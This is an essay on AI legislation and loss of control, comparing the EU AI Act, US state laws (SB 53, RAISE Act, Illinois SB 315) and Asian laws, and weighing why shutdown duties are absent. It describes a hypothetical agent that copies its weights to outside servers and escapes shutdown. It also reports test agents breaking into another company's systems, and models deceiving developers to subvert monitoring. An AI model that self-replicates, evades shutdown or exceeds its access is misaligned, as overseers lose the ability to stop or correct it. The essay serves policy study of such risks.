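# Why AI laws outside the European Union rarely require safeguards against loss of control

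## What a loss-of-control provision is, and five explanations for its absence

In AI policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer, its user or the state, and that control is hard or impossible to regain. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. But few AI laws outside the European Union deal with loss of control, and no known law requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) to be able to shut it down.

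The gap is narrower than people often say. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that name loss of control, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also finds the term in a US Senate bill and in some developers' safety policies.

In one example of loss of control, a company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and gives it access to the company's cloud accounts. The agent copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to servers elsewhere and starts running there. Staff notice and switch off the original, but the copies keep running. The company cannot send them instructions, and nobody knows how many there are. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a virus may do as much damage,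 but that is not loss of control, because the operator can still turn the chatbot off.

The case is invented, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists attempts to avoid shutdown and to obtain outside resources without permission among the warning signs of loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, where it ranges from a rapid escape of this sort to a gradual disempowerment of people. A statute can cover the rapid kind more easily because there is a developer and an event to which the law can attach a duty.

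### Three levels of provision

A loss-of-control provision is a legal rule that addresses loss of control over an AI system, and it can do so at three levels. The weakest only names the risk, listing loss of control among the harms the law concerns. A process duty requires the developer to assess, document, disclose or report the risk. A control duty, the strongest level, requires the developer to be able to stop the system, or allows a public authority to order the developer to stop it.

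A law that only named the risk would have changed nothing for the company with the escaped agent. A process duty would have required the company to test beforehand whether the model could copy itself, write down a planned response, and tell a regulator when the copying happened. A control duty would have required it to build a way to stop the agent before the agent had access to anything. This timing matters because a shutdown order is of little use against copies on servers that no one can find.

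A provision's level is separate from its legal force, since a voluntary code can contain a demanding commitment and a binding statute may only mention the risk. The European rules mix binding and voluntary text, so it is easy to think they contain more than they do.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses control in two places. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the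 preamble that is not itself binding), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that such systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override.

This is a binding control duty, but it has been postponed and applies only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the Future of Life Institute's page on *Article 14*. The stop button is required only "as appropriate and proportionate". Whether the article applies at all depends on how a system is used, so a frontier model does not become high-risk merely by being powerful.

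Articles 51 to 55 contain the relevant rules for the models themselves. Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A legal cut-off of this kind is called a FLOP threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as capability, number of users and access to tools. CSIS puts the number of models above the threshold in May 2026 at about eighteen, based on public estimates.

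Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission, and Articles 53 and 54 contain duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation that have little to do with control. The main duties relevant to control are in *Article 55*, which, in the Future of Life Institute's text, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties are legally binding and have applied since August 2025.

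None of these five articles mentions loss of control, but *Recital 110* does. In the European Commission's text, the risks that deserve attention include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The articles impose a binding process duty, but its connection with loss of control appears only in the recital, which is not binding.

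The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is much more explicit. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must examine for every systemic-risk model; the others concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories set measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and develop or release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 commits them to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. This commits them to stopping a project, but not to being able to stop a running system. The Code's examples of safety mitigations, which range from filtering training data to staged access, include no shutdown mechanism.

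Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

The Commission's strongest power over frontier models is to request that a provider comply with certain obligations, mitigate a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, dates the start of these enforcement powers to 2 August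 2026.

Even so, Article 93 is at most partly a control duty. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are market measures that affect whether customers can get the model. The article does not require a developer to build a means of stopping the model, and it names no power to halt a training run or a company's internal use of its own model, though a lawyer might try to fit such an order under "mitigation measures".

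CSIS reports that EU legislators, including those who wanted the strictest rules, never considered mandatory shutdown authority for general-purpose models, and that member-state governments were reluctant to put any obligations on frontier developers. The "kill switch" in California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went well beyond anything under negotiation in Brussels. Europe also lacks a legal duty to be able to shut down a frontier model. What it has for these models is a process duty and a power over the market, so the question is why other countries fell short of that.

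### Five explanations

One explanation is path dependence, in which earlier choices shape later ones because departing from them is difficult. Many lawmakers came to AI with a data protection statute already in force, an agency to enforce it and officials who knew both, so the easiest AI law to write was an extension of that system. Data protection law starts from an individual whose data someone processes, and a typical remedy is an individual contest right, which lets a person challenge an automated decision or demand an explanation or human review of it. This remedy is poorly suited to an escaped model, because there may be no decision about anyone to appeal against. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that US states have spent years on privacy frameworks that they can adapt to AI, which may make privacy harms easier to address than other AI risks, but they do not extend the argument to loss of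 control. The EU complicates this explanation because it has the best-known data protection law in the world and regulated frontier models anyway. A defender could reply that the EU added those rules late, in a rush after ChatGPT appeared, and that the Commission's original draft had none.

The competition explanation is that a mandatory risk process or shutdown duty burdens a few firms that governments want to host, while much of the protection is lost if a rival state lets its own developers carry on without one. Each government therefore does best by leaving the duty to others. The current US administration comes closest to holding this view officially. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation", and CSIS describes a policy built around winning a race with China. The explanation combines a constant competitive pressure, which should have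 discouraged these rules all along, with the turn against regulation after 2024. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

A government can also take the risk seriously and still prefer not to legislate. Safe practice for frontier models changes quickly, and many of the people who know most about it work for the developers. A statute may lock in an early guess, whereas a company can revise a voluntary commitment in weeks. A company on good terms with officials may also show them its models before release. The UK took roughly this approach in 2023, when its government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* named loss of control among the risks of frontier AI and encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. Developers tend to like this approach too, because it leaves the decisions with them.

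Lack of expertise is the most practical of the five explanations. Someone has to decide which models a control duty covers, what counts as a shutdown, and how an inspector would check. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues that governments have no common framework for analysing the risk, and finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to it. Even the EU is short of staff. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Most ministries elsewhere could hardly be better staffed. The UK is evidence against this explanation, however, because it has hired experts without passing such a law. In their statement, the same experts praise its AI Security Institute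 for recruiting from the leading developers, and remark that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

Another possible explanation is that lawmakers don't believe in the danger. Legislative time is scarce, and deepfakes and biased hiring tools have victims who can testify. A lawmaker who thinks a model is very unlikely to escape human control has good reason to leave that risk for later. Curl and Rozenshtein's guide for policymakers sorts AI harms under six headings, from disinformation to psychological harm, and loss of control is not one of them. The omission is only weak evidence for this explanation, since a list can leave out a risk for many reasons. RAND calls loss of control increasingly plausible, citing signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, but this explanation depends only on what lawmakers believed when they drafted or voted.

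The five lead to different expectations about the record:

| Explanation | Where provisions should be missing | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Countries whose AI bill grew out of a privacy statute or a privacy agency | From the first draft, whatever the political climate | Never proposed; plenty of individual contest rights instead |
| Competition and the turn against regulation | Places that host frontier developers or hope to | At all times if the standing pressure is enough; mainly after 2024 if the turn was decisive | Proposed and removed, with the costliest duties going first |
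| Voluntary commitments | Countries with pledges from developers or agreements with them | From 2023, until a pledge visibly fails | Absent from law but present in pledges |
| Lack of expertise | States with few technical staff | Until the state hires or founds an institute | Never proposed, or left to later regulations |
| Doubt about the risk | Countries whose officials dismiss it | Until an incident or a striking demonstration | Never proposed at any level, even by name |

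### Never proposed, or proposed and removed

The right-hand column distinguishes absent provisions that were never proposed from those that were proposed and removed. A provision counts as never proposed if no official draft contained it, and as proposed and removed if a draft contained it but someone struck it out, vetoed it or let it lapse. A shutdown duty for general-purpose models was never proposed in the EU, but was proposed and removed in California.

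Path dependence, missing expertise and doubt about the risk best explain provisions that nobody proposed, because each would keep a drafter from proposing one. They explain much less well why a legislature would write, debate and then delete a clause, since whoever drafted it knew of the risk, took it seriously and found the wording. Competition easily explains a deletion, especially when the deleted clause would have burdened developers and the text that stays mentions the risk but requires little of them. A preference for voluntary commitments could explain either case, but if it was the reason for a deletion, someone should be on record citing a pledge as the substitute.

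The match is loose. Drafters may leave out what they expect industry to block, so competition can prevent a proposal as well as defeat one. Doubt can also end a bill late in the process if the doubters are in the governor's office. The material is also biased, because removing a provision produces amendments, hearing transcripts and veto messages, while never proposing one leaves almost no record. Simply counting documents will therefore overstate the support for competition as an explanation.

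### How evidence can tell the explanations apart

A law's lack of a shutdown duty does not favour any of the five explanations over the others, because all five predict it. An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under its rivals, and it is stronger evidence when the difference is larger.

Political scientists who study the causes of single cases use two kinds of test named by Stephen Van Evera. One is the hoop test, which checks for something that should be true if an explanation is correct. For instance, if data protection law shaped a country's AI bill, that country must have had such a law, or drawn on another country's, before it wrote the bill. Dozens of countries would pass this test, so passing is only weak evidence for the explanation, but the explanation is very unlikely to hold for a country that fails.

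In a smoking-gun test, by contrast, passing nearly proves an explanation, and failing weakens it only slightly. For example, the competition explanation would pass if a governor's staff had written in a memo that they cut a shutdown clause because a developer threatened to leave the state. Not finding such a memo would be only weak evidence against the explanation, since people seldom write such things down.

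A small calculation, using only invented probabilities, shows the difference. It assumes that competition and doubt are the only possible reasons for the gap in one state's law, and that each has a 50% chance of being the reason. Each row starts again from 50% and adds a single observation.

| Observation | Probability if competition is the reason | Probability if doubt is the reason | Ratio | New probability of competition |
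|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law has no shutdown duty | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |
| A draft had the duty; the final law drops it but still names the risk | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
| The memo turns up | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| The memo does not turn up | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% |

The ratio multiplies the odds. In the second row, even odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The memo would be unlikely even if competition was the reason (0.20), but it is the strongest evidence in the table because it would be almost impossible if doubt was the reason.

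One can multiply the ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent, and AI laws often are not. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between the EU Code and the US state laws to the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups working on all of them, and New York's final text converged with California's on which models it covers. If one state leaves out a clause because another did, the two omissions are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. More than one explanation can also be true. Doubt may explain why one parliament never addressed loss of control, and cost may explain why another deleted a provision, so the explanations have to be compared separately for each gap before the results are combined.

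## What the enacted laws say

The three US state laws that name loss of control are all recent. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act on 19 December (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only California's law is in effect; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The national AI laws of South Korea, Japan, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan are much less relevant to an escaped model, although officials might be able to use some of their general powers against one.

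The three state laws share so much wording that a close reading of California's covers most of the other two.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the number of models now above the threshold at only a handful, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law also applies to developers based outside California if people in the state can use their models.

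California's SB 53 first mentions loss of control in its opening findings, which explain why the state passed the law. The findings, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a possible source of catastrophe. Much like recitals in EU law, findings impose no duties, but the law's binding sections also address loss of control.

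It does so first in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has two parts. The first requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second requires that the incident involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

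This last clause is the law's main provision on loss of control, and it is fairly broad. The words "or user" extend it to a model that escapes a customer's control even though the developer could still switch it off. But the definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions bit by bit. Escape is also not a catastrophe in itself, so a developer has to consider it only so far as it could lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

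The definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state, is narrower. It lists four kinds of event, and the hypothetical agent that copies itself to outside servers shows how much each one covers.

| Reportable incident in SB 53 | Would the escaped agent count? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury | Only if someone is hurt |
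| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Only if the escape leads to harm of the kind the definition describes |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Only if someone is hurt |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, if the agent hid the copying; not if it copied itself openly |

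A company could therefore completely lose control of a model and not have to report it, provided that the model hurt and deceived nobody. The law also does not define loss of control, so a company and the state could disagree about whether it had happened, for example if staff regained control after an hour.

The deception clause is the most useful of the four as an early warning, because it is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. The exception for tests is sensible, since developers routinely run tests designed to elicit deception, and a duty to report every result would overwhelm the state with reports. A model that deceives its testers while being tested for something else is a more difficult case. That deception should still be reportable, because the exception covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior".

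It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required anyone to report a 2026 incident that many people would call a loss of control, at least for a time. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). OpenAI called this a warning shot and wrote that such agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. Newsweek mentions no injuries. If there were none, a duty to report would most likely have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than merely getting past its controls, and on whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

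When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A system that can copy itself in minutes could spread well before the 15-day deadline. The office reviews the reports, may pass them to the legislature or the federal government, and will publish anonymized information once a year from 2027, but it has no power to order the developer to stop anything.

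### A process duty that developers fill in themselves

The law's main preventive measure requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights against theft, and how it responds to incidents. The tenth topic is the catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

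Attention to internal use matters because a model can escape before its developer sells it. California's process duty addresses this risk more directly than the European Commission's powers over the market, although the duty gives the state only information.

A developer must describe how it "approaches" mitigation, but the law sets no minimum. A framework could cover every topic, include no means of shutting a model down, and still comply. The company is, however, legally bound by whatever it has written. If its framework promises that staff can halt every running copy of a model, breaking that promise can lead to a civil penalty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum in California as $1 million per violation. The company can also withdraw the promise, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

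So a developer in California can take on something like a control duty, but only voluntarily and only for as long as it likes. This is deliberate. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how the state is putting the law into practice, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own risk management, and public bodies then check their claims. To help with this checking, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, and the Attorney General enforces the penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

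The checking is limited, though, because a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could plausibly cite safety to redact details of how it would contain an escaped model, so the public may learn that a plan exists but not whether it would work.

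### California's proposed shutdown power

The state government evidently agrees that a power to stop a model is missing. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists "NEW: Emergency shutdown authority" among the headline changes, which suggests that SB 53 does not already contain that authority.

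These proposals include both forms of a control duty. According to Newsweek, they call for several layers of intervention instead of a single off switch, and most incidents would become reportable within 48 hours. But they are recommendations, and no one can be fined for ignoring them. They came out of an order issued on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

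California enacted two more AI laws that month, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. Both laws regulate those who check AI systems, and neither creates a duty to keep the systems under control. They may make such a duty easier to enforce if one is enacted later, since someone would have to test whether a shutdown procedure works.

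### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act, and the governor then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The amending bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracking service LegiPlex (2026). The final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines catastrophic risk and the four kinds of reportable incident in almost the same words as California's law, and it sets the same computing and revenue thresholds.

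New York's law differs from California's mostly in procedure. A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It must also describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives a regulator a slightly firmer basis for enforcement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system and can write rules. The office may ask for more reporting, such as information after an incident, but a rule requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism would be hard to justify because the office's power is to implement a law about transparency.

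In New York, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the office can ask for further information. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, along with any fees it owes. Over a full year the penalty comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the clause covers.

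The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions. It also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires a disclosure statement that developers must renew every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, or access to people who do. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days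 of receiving it.

The auditor evaluates the company's compliance and does not have to test the model. The auditor can ask for proof that the developer rehearsed a shutdown twice a year, for example, only if the developer's framework commits it to doing so. The law does require a "detailed assessment" of the developer's "internal controls", but that is an accounting term for how a company supervises its own staff and procedures, not for whether anyone can control the AI.

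The Illinois law is the most demanding of the three because it requires an outside audit of whether a developer follows its published framework. In California and New York, a developer's failure to follow its framework might go unnoticed until an incident or a whistleblower exposed it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent audit in either state's law. It lists maximum penalties in Illinois of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

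John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and defends their shared reliance on mandatory transparency, calling it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against a law that specifies how to build a shutdown mechanism, since the method might be out of date within a year. It is less persuasive against a law that specifies only the result, such as requiring a developer to be able to halt every copy of a model running on its own servers within an hour. Such a rule would leave the engineering to the company, much as the framework duty does now.

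The United States has no federal counterpart to these state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill, was still a discussion draft when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with them, and the White House's executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme, as Crowell & Moring note. More states may pass similar laws. CSIS points to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on published safety frameworks.

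### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the nearest national equivalent to the state laws. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by presidential decree that matches the American figure. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

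Article 32 imposes a process duty but doesn't specify which risks it covers. A developer could thoroughly assess bias, misuse and faulty output without ever considering whether the system might escape. The ministry sets the details in a notice and guidelines, which it can change without going back to parliament. Adding loss of control to the risks listed there could remove most of the difference between this law and California's. However, the developer would still only have to assess the risk, not ensure that it could stop the system.

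If the ministry investigates and finds a violation of the Act, it can order the operator to stop or correct it, but the order can cover only the violation. A developer that had carried out every assessment and filed every report might have violated nothing, even if its model escaped. The ministry could argue that the escape proves the developer failed to reduce the risk as Article 32 requires, and that suspending the system is the only way to correct this. That reading is possible, but it would be a strained basis for an emergency order, which has to take effect before any legal dispute is resolved. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

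The Act also requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or energy supply. This duty, like the one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, depends on what a system is used for.

### Other countries in Asia

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly encourages AI research and use. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, but there are no penalties if they don't. The Act's examples of risks are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government may investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance, but it cannot order developers to act when they have lost control of a model. Under the three-level scheme, the Act contains no loss-of-control provision.

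China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article, Article 20, requires the state to support research, computing infrastructure and training data, improve ethical rules, and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. It does not mention loss of control or impose any duties on developers, although officials could cite it as a basis for more specific rules.

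China's interim measures on generative AI, binding since 2023, have more force because authorities can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to systems a company develops and uses internally. The European power of recall is also limited to AI on the market. China's safety frameworks discuss loss of control more openly, but they are not binding.

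Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that no law outside the EU imposes a control duty. It makes human control over AI systems a general principle and requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can supervise and intervene. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and the authorities may require them to do so. This power to order a suspension meets half of the definition of a control duty.

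The Vietnamese power is general, however. It would cover a faulty medical device as well as an escaped agent, and the law does not single out frontier models. A duty to suspend a system after an incident may imply that the developer should have the means to do so, but it does not require frontier developers to build those means in advance or show that they work. Vietnam also has no frontier developers. Its government could order a foreign company's model off the Vietnamese market, but it could not enforce a shutdown on the company's servers abroad.

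Kazakhstan's law, signed in November 2025, sorts AI systems by risk, bans some manipulative uses and requires those who run the systems to manage risk. These duties are general and procedural, and the law sets no threshold aimed at frontier models. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets out principles for the government, including human autonomy and safety, and requires ministries to develop a way of classifying risks. It leaves any obligations for developers to later legislation.

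The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, even though its government was among the first to name loss of control as a risk in an official document. Canada has none either. A general AI bill lapsed there in 2025 before parliament could pass it.

### The laws compared

The table gives the strongest level each law reaches on loss of control and notes which general provisions would cover an escaped model only incidentally. Text in quotation marks is quoted from the law, and the rest is paraphrased.

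| Law | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant wording | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Process duty; names the risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Process duty; names the risk |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Applies from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | "perform an independent audit of compliance" | Process duty with an outside audit; names the risk |
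| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | Identify, assess and reduce risks across the system's life | General process duty |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | In force | Companies should try to cooperate with government policy | None |
| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force | The state strengthens risk monitoring and assessment | None |
| Vietnam, AI law | In force | Authorities may require suspension after a serious incident | General control duty, not aimed at frontier models |
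| Kazakhstan, AI law | In force | Those who run AI systems manage their risks | General process duty |
| Taiwan, AI Basic Act | In force | Human autonomy and safety as principles for government | None |
| United Kingdom, Canada | No frontier AI statute | | None |

Laws in three American states address loss of control, and do so more explicitly than the articles of the EU's AI Act. The common complaint that AI laws outside Europe ignore the problem is therefore wrong about those states. However, no law in the EU or outside Europe requires the developer of a frontier model to build and maintain a way to shut the model down.

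The laws leave two gaps, which may have different causes. Japan's and Taiwan's laws and China's Article 20 do not mention loss of control, and South Korea's Article 32 does not single it out. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois knew about the risk and described it in their laws, but did not require developers to be able to stop their models. Doubt about the risk or ignorance of it could explain the first gap, but is a much less convincing explanation for the second.

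A law's wording is a poor guide to why it doesn't go further. New York's findings closely follow California's, including the sentence about the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, but New York's version omits the list that names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The omission is weak evidence that the drafters doubted the risk of loss of control, because they left out the other risks too and still included loss of control among the incidents that a developer must report. They may have wanted a shorter or vaguer sentence, or may have been settling a disagreement that the text doesn't record. Earlier drafts, and the people who wrote them, are better evidence of motive.

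## Where the drafts came from: the influence of data protection law

Canada and Brazil each drafted a general AI bill in 2022, and neither bill has become law. Canada put its AI act inside a privacy bill, and privacy specialists helped write Brazil's. If data protection law explains why so few AI laws deal with loss of control, its influence should be visible in these two bills. Their drafts, amendments and the arguments over them show what the drafters borrowed and from whom.

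### From a privacy right to an AI bill

Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) ties path dependence to increasing returns, meaning that the longer people follow an arrangement, the more they gain by keeping it. Pierson took four causes from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning by doing, the advantage of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will carry on. All four apply to a data protection agency. It is expensive to found, its staff get better at one kind of case, companies hire compliance officers to deal with it, and people expect it to last.

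James Mahoney's *Path Dependence in Historical Sociology* (2000) has a stricter definition. It covers only sequences that start with a contingent event, one that earlier conditions did not make likely, and then follow a pattern that is hard to leave. By this standard, a resemblance between an AI bill and a privacy law counts as path dependence only if the drafters had another design open to them and the privacy law made that design harder to choose.

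Accounts of this influence usually start with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, although a 1995 EU directive already had a similar rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under most of the exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, and China's and South Korea's let them refuse some decisions or demand an explanation.

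Data protection specialists know how to write a right to an explanation, a requirement for an impact assessment and a role for the data protection agency. The AI bills they help draft therefore tend to contain those provisions and to regulate decisions about people, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Such bills may not cover an AI agent that escapes human control, because the agent need not have made any decision of that kind.

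Data protection law has other tools, though. The GDPR requires impact assessments for risky uses of data and notice of a data breach within 72 hours, the same deadline New York and Illinois set for AI incidents. Cybersecurity rules also use that deadline, so the states may have taken it from there. A drafter could turn either tool into a process duty on loss of control by changing what the developer has to look for. Borrowing from data protection law makes some clauses easier to write without preventing drafters from adding others.

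### Canada: an AI act inside a privacy bill

Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, had three parts: a new privacy statute for companies, a tribunal to hear appeals under it, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The innovation ministry was responsible for all three. The privacy statute included a provision similar to but weaker than Article 22 of the GDPR. It let people ask for an explanation of an automated prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them.

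AIDA had no such right, but it still focused on individuals. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. Under this definition, an escaped model would have caused no harm if it had not yet hurt anyone or had damaged only public institutions.

Another part of AIDA fits the explanation badly. Although the bill was developed alongside a privacy statute, it contained a stronger power to stop AI systems than the laws that mention loss of control do. Section 17 would have let the minister order those responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using or offering it if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. The power covered a company's internal use as well as its sales. Like Vietnam's equally general power to order a suspension, it would have met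 half of the definition of a control duty, but it did not require developers to build a way of stopping their systems.

The choice of regulator doesn't fit the data protection explanation either. Canada already had a Privacy Commissioner, who would have enforced the privacy part of C-27, but the government kept enforcement of AIDA within its own ministry.

ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill was introduced. According to the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed substantive amendments to AIDA on 28 November 2023, and the committee would hold only five hearings after that. The amendments listed classes of high-impact systems and added duties for general-purpose ones. A witness told the committee that both changes mirrored the EU's rules, according to testimony republished on openparliament.ca.

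Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, objected in a submission to parliament that a system involved in any aspect of employment would count as high-impact even if a person made the final decision. It also asked that no system be classed as both general-purpose and high-impact. The debate evidently still centred on decisions about people. But the drafters had also begun to copy the EU, which by 2023 may have influenced AIDA more than the accompanying privacy statute did.

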